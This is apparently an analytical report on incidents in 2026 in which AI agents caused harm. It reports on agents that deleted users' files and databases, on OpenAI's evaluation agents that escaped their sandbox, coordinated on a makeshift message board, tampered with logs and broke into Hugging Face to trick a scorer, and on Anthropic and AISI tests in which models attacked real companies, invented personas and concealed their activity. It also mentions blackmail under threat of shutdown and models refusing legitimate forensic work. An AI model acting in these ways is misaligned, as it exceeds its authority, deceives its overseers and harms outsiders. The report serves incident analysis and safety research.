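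### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. One of the most detailed surviving accounts is a Russian article, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026). Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

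According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the developer had asked the agent to refresh a second copy of the project, which was software for analysing historical stock-options data. An existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote another that would delete the old copy first. The old copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

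Antipov reports that the script logged 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were files in the old copy, as intended, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live. The script also damaged the project's Git folder, which holds the history of earlier versions, and the developer had no up-to-date copy anywhere else. After the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. Claude Code has a sandbox, but on Windows it works only with an additional Linux component.

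### What a faster reaction would have saved

The loss formula roughly estimates how much a person could have saved by stopping the script. The script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, an average of about 468 a second.

| Response time | Live files lost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | about 470 | 1% |
| 10 seconds | about 4,700 | 10% |
| 30 seconds | about 14,000 | 29% |
| 1 minute | about 28,000 | 58% |
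| 103 seconds or more | 48,218 | 100% |

Even someone who noticed the problem, understood it and stopped the script within 10 seconds would have lost about 4,700 files. The engineer in the earlier example, who needed 12 minutes after the alarm, would not have saved any files.

Even these figures are probably too favourable, because the developer had asked for a fresh copy, and deleting files was a sensible part of making one. Someone watching could have recognised the problem only by checking where the files were, or by knowing that the old copy held about 7,000 files and noticing that more than that had been deleted. Losing a small share of the files can also do a lot of damage. A program missing a tenth of its files may not run at all, and if the Git folder was deleted early, the developer would have lost the usual means of restoring the other deleted files even if the agent had been stopped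 quickly.

The script may also have deleted live files at an uneven rate. If it removed the old copy's own files first, it did no harm for about 14 seconds and then deleted live files at about 540 a second. A person who happened to interrupt it during those 14 seconds would have lost nothing.

Some deletions take longer. *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post by Saw_Moe on Google's developer forum, reproduces an agent's admission that it wiped the source code of an entire web app while trying to remove one folder. The agent said the command had been running for more than 16 minutes. Someone who knew what the command was doing could have stopped it in that time, although the most valuable files may have been lost in the first few seconds.

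### The Swedish television season

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. Gil (2026) retold the story in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, writing that the production company Mastiff had given the agent access to its server and that nobody could recover the files. Tom's Hardware described the agent as unsupervised in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. It is unclear what the agent was supposed to be doing or how long the deletion took.

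Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, denied that AI was responsible. TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). The broadcaster moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027 because the season needed a full re-edit, which suggests that the original footage survived.

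TV4 might prefer to keep a supplier's AI agent out of the news, but its own explanation, that it made a mistake and its backup failed, is also embarrassing. Because only anonymous sources blame an agent, the case should not count as evidence about agents unless someone produces a record of what ran on the server. It does show that an organisation can lose months of work to a deletion, whether or not an agent was responsible.

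### What collections of cases can show

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a larger collection from the security company Cyera, covers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Readers can use it to learn which kinds of failure happen and which safeguards were missing, but not how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. With hypothetical totals of 10 million and 10 billion sessions, for example, the rate would be about one case in every 53,000 sessions or one in every 53 million.

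The number of failures is also uncertain. Companies have little reason to publicise an agent's mistake once they have repaired it, so many cases probably never become public. A collection based on news reports could also easily include cases wrongly, such as the Swedish television season. Entries may also go out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

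Cyera sells products that monitor AI agents and protect data from them, so it benefits if customers think such failures are common. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring how often they happen, but not to dismiss the individual cases. Developers' own logs would be a better source for failure rates because they also record the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Error or disregard of an instruction

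In most of the known deletions, the agent seems to have had a reason to delete something but was wrong about what it was deleting. Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac after accidentally adding the user's home folder to a list of project folders to remove, according to an explanation from Claude quoted in Willison (2025). Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a developer who let Claude Opus 5 work directly on the database of a personal website in July 2026. Within ten minutes the agent had treated the live database as temporary and wiped all 22 tables, though the developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources. In August the same model deleted a developer's home folder after mistaking it for a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

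| Case | What the agent meant to delete | What it deleted |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A volume used for testing | The live database |
| Stock-options project, September 2026 | An old copy of the project | The project itself |
| Mac user, December 2025 | Some project folders | Most of the user's files |
| Personal website, July 2026 | The contents of a temporary database | The live database |
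| Developer's computer, August 2026 | A temporary backup | The home folder |

People make this mistake too, but they usually know which folder holds their own work. An agent has to infer this from names and settings, and Abdelwahab observes that it may not distinguish a test system from one that keeps a business running.

Replit's agent is the clearest case of disregard, because Lemkin had told it repeatedly to change nothing. But it may also have misread the state of the database, since SaaStr says it ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. Lemkin's instructions may also have had little influence on the model's output by that point in a very long session. Without the model's reasoning from just before the deletion, nobody can say whether it recognised that it was breaking them.

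The PocketOS agent was wrong about what the deletion would affect, but it had also been given one rule against guessing and another against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. The second rule, as the agent quoted it, covered Git commands, which manage versions of code, so deleting a storage volume broke its obvious purpose but not quite its wording. The agent's written confession does not prove that it knowingly broke its rules, although Crane treats it as proof. The agent wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question, and might have written something similar whatever the cause. An agent's commands are better evidence than its later statements, which can be definite and wrong, as when Replit's agent said that Lemkin's data could not be restored.

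### Access and copies

The speed of these deletions is a poor guide to how much people lost in the end. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, but all of the data was recovered. The stock-options project took more than eleven times as long to delete, and its developer had no current copy to restore.

The fastest of these commands finished before anyone watching could have interrupted them, so the outcome depended on what access people had granted, what approvals they had required and what backups they had kept. In each confirmed case, narrower access would have prevented the loss, which supports the writers who trust ordinary engineering.

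It also weakens their premise that people choose what an agent can reach. SaaStr and Crane had both granted access without realising it. SaaStr did not know that its development database was also its live one, and Crane did not know that a token for managing web addresses could delete his company's data. Nor did they know what backups they had. Lemkin's agent told him that no earlier version survived, and Crane spent more than a day believing that three months of bookings were gone when Railway still had the data.

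## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Most of the coding agents' deletions took seconds or minutes, but agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 took days to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Both companies have published detailed timelines, so readers can compare how long people had to intervene at each stage with how long they took.

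### An evaluation with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents worked in a sandbox, without the safeguards its products have, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Most of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

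Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to test the limits of the sandbox.

### Warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but in May agents in training runs began leaving notes on an internal service that supplied them with software, which they came to use as a message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both activities around then.

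On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, so it continued.

A week later, late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. This time the responders discovered that agents had administrator access. They took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses they had found and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. But the leaders of incident detection and response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although the June investigation had identified it.

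OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC) and had a new message board by that afternoon. The repairs had closed specific gaps, but the agents were still looking for others. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier board and internet access were available, so the model could have learned from both.

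### From the internet to administrator access

The main events of the break-in were:

- **10 July, 09:41:** An agent shared working credentials for Hugging Face accounts with the other agents.
- **11 July, 04:38:** An agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems.
- **11 July, 16:07:** An agent first ran its own command on a Hugging Face machine.
- **11 July, 22:43:** Agents gained administrator access to several clusters, which are groups of connected machines.
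- **13 July, 00:50:** Agents downloaded private source code.
- **13 July, 14:14:** The last recorded action took place, after Hugging Face had cut off network access.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT company noze's summary of Hugging Face's findings, gives the time of 22:43. That time implies that the agents went from one machine to administrator access in about six and a half hours. OpenAI gives a looser figure of under 13 hours, which appears to include the agents' first changes to the clusters early on 12 July.

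### How fast the agents worked

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, reconstructs the attack. According to an extract on Schneier on Security, the investigators recovered about 17,600 actions spanning almost 108 hours. The daily counts reported by noze varied widely.

| Date | Recovered actions | Average per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
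| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 175 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up communications |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Looking for a way in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 | Copying data and trying to keep access |

The agents averaged about 163 actions an hour over the whole period, or one every 22 seconds. Even on the busiest day, they averaged only one every 11 seconds. A person can type short commands at that rate for a while, but would need 13 or 14 eight-hour days to complete all 17,600 actions at one every 22 seconds.

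The agents needed less than five days because many of them worked in parallel around the clock, which mattered more than the speed of any one action. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack took an average of only about 25 recovered actions each. The true average was higher, since Hugging Face could not recover every action. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but the few that succeeded gradually gave the agents a way through.

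### Cooperation between the agents

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July.

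Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some agents became coordinators and assigned work to others. The agents also developed conventions for asking one another to wait or for vetoing a plan, but these did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a high-stakes proposal, which was too short even for other agents, and went ahead when none replied.

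The agents also used the message board to share discoveries. After one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's internal files, another repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds switched to the attack within hours. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. If defenders had blocked one agent, hundreds of others would still have had the same information.

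Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. For example, several ended their runs early so that the others could learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool and thinks this behaviour carried over to the improvised board.

### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, whereas Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the evaluation's solutions.

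Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine their records and reject improperly obtained answers. They spent days looking for a way around this check, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

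The researchers looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. An AI system classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, with many in both groups. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60%. The researchers did not check these labels closely, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few refused or limited their actions. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, citing "huge ethical risks".

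The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, which could have made them harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of these were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they meant to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That claim is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it gave the researchers, unless the monitors use different records.

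These findings are preliminary. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse most of this material, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they write that they disclosed any removals important to their conclusions.

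### Hugging Face's response

The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Hugging Face cut off the agents on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after they first obtained internal data.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security signals, which helped it discover the break-in by connecting several of them. But noze reports that several security systems had produced signals during the attack and that Hugging Face gave them too low a priority, so it was slow to connect them. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

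Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials that the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. Speed matters because an intruder can use a stolen credential until someone revokes it. The attackers had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that fuller decoding recovered.

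Safety measures on commercial models slowed this work. Hugging Face first tried models from outside providers, but they refused to process the attackers' commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. According to noze, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

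The disclosure gives no figure for the time lost to the refusals. They affected the investigation, so they probably delayed the company's understanding of the damage more than its detection of the attack. Hugging Face does not blame safeguards in general, and advises companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

Hugging Face's action slowed the attack, but so did an unexplained halt among the agents. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the researchers' analysis identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs. The remaining agents still downloaded source code almost a day later. Without the halt, Hugging Face might have faced a much larger attack that Sunday.

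### OpenAI's response

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The alert was not about Hugging Face. Agents in the same kind of evaluation were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and some were using material that earlier agents had left behind. They continued while staff investigated:

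- At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.
- At 15:59 they took control of an underlying machine.
- At 16:48 they created an administrator account.
- At 17:34 an agent completed an evaluation task.

At 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert, responders began to stop the runs.

OpenAI identified its role the next day, largely by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them, and the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI made the link public on 21 July.

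OpenAI took longer to stop all the related models. It blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Two days later it stopped training and running the model and others derived from it. But on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. The company is now building a tool to find and halt particular kinds of evaluation across all its systems, which would have made the shutdown easier.

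### Where people lost time

In this incident, people lost time detecting the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the agents, but seldom because a single action was too fast.

| Stage | Time available | Time people took | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June alert | 14 days before agents obtained Hugging Face's internal data | 8 days to take the service offline, but testing resumed 2 days later | Judgement |
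| Agents online again on 8 July | 76 hours before they obtained Hugging Face's internal data | 11.5 days until OpenAI's next reported alert | Detection |
| Agents inside Hugging Face | 18 hours from the first internal data to administrator access, 44 hours to the download of source code | 58 hours to the last recorded action | Detection |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July | 2 hours 40 minutes before agents read the stored secrets | 5 hours 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs | Judgement |
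| Shutting down related models | No further harm reported | 4 to 10 days from the alert | Stopping |

The available times start at the first event that someone could have noticed. A normal monitoring system may not have raised an alarm until later, so these times may overstate how long the defenders had to respond.

The June alert was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. Responders had traced the activity to the evaluation and could have stopped the run, but they judged this unnecessary. The later outage forced them to act, but they restarted the tests without understanding how the agents were cooperating. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

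After 8 July, detection was the main problem. Even at a third of their actual speed, the agents would have obtained Hugging Face's internal data after about 230 hours, before OpenAI's next alert at about 276 hours. The monitoring that OpenAI says would have given more than a day's warning might have alerted it in time, but OpenAI made that estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

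On 19 July, by contrast, speed mattered more. Staff had less than three hours after the alert to protect the stored secrets, but their investigation took much longer. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 13:00 on 19 July, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

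The same rule might have changed the decision in June, because responders had established that the alarm was real. Under the rule, staff no longer need to be sure of danger before they stop a test, so they will sometimes interrupt harmless work. OpenAI also plans to end evaluations automatically if the people it alerts do not respond.

Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

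### What the agents damaged

The agents obtained credentials for many of Hugging Face's internal systems, ran code on 41 of its production machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to ExploitGym and a similar evaluation, CyberGym. They also read records of searches on Hugging Face's dataset service.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and its published software was clean. The agents read an internal database but did not change it, according to noze, and network records rule out a bulk copy. The agents also proposed a change to a private code repository, but nobody merged it.

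The agents also accessed four other public services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*). OpenAI had to rebuild a cluster, a database and storage in its own research environment, but says its products and customer data were unaffected.

Hugging Face could revoke the stolen credentials and rebuild its machines, but it could not undo the disclosure of private data and code. In that sense the agents did irreversible damage, though apparently on a small scale.

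The agents could have done much more damage. For about 40 hours they had administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and deleting or altering systems there might have disrupted many users. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. They were looking for information about a test, so destroying Hugging Face's systems would not have helped them, but attackers who wanted to destroy those systems would have had the same 40 hours to do it.

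## Why agents have taken harmful actions nobody asked for

Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Most of the coding agents that deleted their users' data seem instead to have confused one folder or database with another. A warning is more likely to stop an agent that has made a mistake than one that finds reasons to ignore warnings. Four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models provide some of the best evidence on how agents come to ignore warnings, because Anthropic could re-run the models from chosen points and change what they saw.

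### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

All four break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations that an outside company, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. The evaluations were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information (the flag). The prompts described a fictional scenario and stated that Claude had no internet access. Claude did have access, because the test environment was misconfigured and neither company had noticed. The prompts also did not specify which systems were off limits.

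The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products, as is usual in such tests. They still had their normal safety training, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not end the task | Took control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its budget of text |
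| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan relied on a public software registry, which it could really reach | Published a malicious package and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

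Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, so there were seven harmful runs in all. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours and involved a single model working alone.

In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts, or records of runs, and it found three of the incidents. That search missed the fourth, so Anthropic extended it to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models, so it may have missed some incidents. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

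### How Anthropic studied the models' reasoning

Anthropic published its assessment in September 2026. Its investigators read the reasoning the models wrote between actions. They also paused the recorded runs at many points and asked the model questions, such as whether its actions might affect real people.

The most informative method was to edit the evidence in front of a model and re-run it from a chosen point. For example, a model that attacks a website only because it thinks the site is fake should stop when it sees clear signs that the site is real. If it attacks just as often, its belief about the site did not cause the attacks.

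The investigators also examined the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. One tool turns activations into short plain-language descriptions, and another scores how closely the activations match particular words.

None of these methods is fully reliable. A model may leave things out of its written reasoning, and its answers changed with the wording of the questions. The re-runs began partway through a run, so the model might have continued what it was already doing. The tools for reading activations can produce false descriptions. AI graders sorted most of the results, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

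### Biased reasoning

Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The clearest example is Mythos 5, which decided early in its run to publish a malicious software package for its fictional target to install. It then noticed signs that the package registry was real, and wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay".

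The agent nevertheless concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers around it showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. When real companies' security scanners later installed the package, the agent treated them as a scripted part of the exercise.

To test whether the model could read the evidence correctly, the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classed 79% of the results as real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

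This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the investigators asked the copies a question that the model did not have to answer during the run. But even among the results it took a position on, the model called fewer than 2% real.

The model also became less likely to acknowledge possible real-world effects as the run went on. It did so in up to 88% of its answers shortly after committing to the plan, but in around 15% by about its 250th action, even though evidence that its surroundings were real had been growing. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when it was told that no operator would read the answer, compared with 13% otherwise.

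It is unclear whether the model in any sense knew that the internet was real. For 44 of the 234 actions where its reasoning described the environment as simulated, one tool described the model's activations as a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence, and found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

The behaviour was misaligned, whether or not the model lied. A harmful action based on a false belief would normally be a mistake, but here the model held the belief partly because of how it treated the evidence, and the belief allowed the model to continue.

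### Recklessness

The second behaviour, recklessness, is a willingness to take harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task. Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it found a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it described the website as real and the 433 people in the site's records as real users. It then downloaded their e-mail addresses, read private data and deleted an account.

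When the investigators asked the model during the attack whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. It assumed that the company probably had an arrangement with the organisers, because it could reach the website from the exercise's network. When they then asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. So it could work out the right answer, but in re-runs without these questions, its reasoning mentioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

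### What made the models stop

Mythos 5 often went ahead even with evidence that its surroundings were real. When investigators added such evidence just before it committed to publishing the package, the share of re-runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in roughly 45% of re-runs. It gave up its original route only when the results included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of re-runs.

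Reminding the model of its limits worked less well once it had taken a few more steps. The investigators inserted a message telling it to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of re-runs when the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in a run of between 10 and 34 hours, so three steps took it about one to three minutes on average. Someone supervising such an agent would be safer withdrawing its access than sending it a message.

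Opus 4.7 was influenced far more by being told it lacked permission than by evidence that the company was real. In re-runs from one point in its original run, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time, and a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice in the company's own system that outsiders had no permission to enter cut the figure to 23%, and most of those re-runs involved only reading. A firm message from the operator cut it to zero.

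The internal research model stopped by itself after it recognised the name of a real company. When the investigators re-ran it from that point and followed it for up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the re-runs.

How worrying this is depends on whether each decision to continue or stop is independent of the last. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and about 90% within 400. If it tended to repeat its earlier decision, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

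Giving a model a way to end its task made a large difference. When the investigators told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four steps of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task when it realised it could no longer reach its target, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine.

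### Hours in which nobody intervened

These models acted slowly enough for people to stop them. Mythos 5 committed to its plan at about its 67th action and published the package at about its 1,400th. Even if the whole run took only 10 hours, at a steady pace about seven hours would have passed between the decision and the harm.

Nobody made use of this time because nobody was monitoring the run as it happened. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such evaluations, and only afterwards. The earliest of the four incidents took place in January 2026 and came to light in August. The first two affected companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

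### Anthropic's change of mind

On 30 July, Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt had told the models they had no internet access, so they had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also somewhat optimistic because its newest model had stopped by itself.

Anthropic withdrew this reading in September and now writes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The re-runs also weakened the case for optimism, since the newest model held back only 5.5% of the time. McKerchar had cited that model's restraint when he described restraint as a second layer of defence, but at that rate it offers little protection.

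The two explanations are compatible. None of the break-ins would have happened if the environment had been closed to the internet, or if the models had stopped at the first good evidence that they were attacking strangers. Anthropic still thinks the false statement in the prompt contributed. It now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model can obey an instruction even if a claim about its surroundings is wrong.

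In the second assessment, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

### Repeating the scenario with other models

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic simulated the situation. Each model was placed on a realistic imitation of the internet and given a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

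These percentages do not predict how often the models would cause harm in real use, because the AI system that ran the simulation was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly, that its surroundings, or at least the people it was dealing with, were fake. Attacking an imaginary company harms nobody, but Mythos 5 gave the same justification on the real internet, where it was wrong. A model that considers harm acceptable in a simulation is therefore safe only if it can reliably tell when it is in one.

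In an older experiment, by contrast, a model resorted to blackmail more often when it concluded that its situation was real. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to e-mail at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. When Anthropic asked the model to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

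The difference might be because the 2025 scenario threatened the model with replacement, whereas the 2026 one gave it a task it could not finish properly. Either way, a model's stated view of whether it is being tested does not change its behaviour in a consistent direction.

Anthropic also tested whether models would try to leave a sandbox during software engineering and data work when nobody had asked them to hack anything. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Sonnet 4.6, an older and less capable model, tried in 70%.

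### What training contributed

Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that were impossible to complete and rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and one without them. Employees found the version trained without the exercises much more usable, and the tests available at the time showed only a slight decline in alignment, so Anthropic released that one. It now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

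A later experiment supports this conclusion. Anthropic took a copy of the model from the same midpoint in training and gave it a broader set of such exercises. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

Another likely influence is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Models learn partly by trial and error on many practice tasks, and some of those tasks have flaws that reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such flawed tasks, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, where it could finish the task only by carrying out the attack. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight models that Anthropic had released, including Mythos 5, never did.

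The experiment shows that learning to cheat can make a model more willing to attack outsiders, but not that this happened to Mythos 5 or to OpenAI's agents. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared while Anthropic was training its models but did not become more common as training went on.

### Deception in a British government test

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described in its *Incident Report* how it had set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

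Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

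Anthropic's finding that Claude concealed nothing applies only to its own four cases. The same model did conceal things in AISI's tests, where a person was blocking it. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task and does not attribute it to any separate goal. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

The design of AISI's test also contributed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge legitimately and still targeted outsiders, so a seemingly impossible task cannot be the whole explanation.

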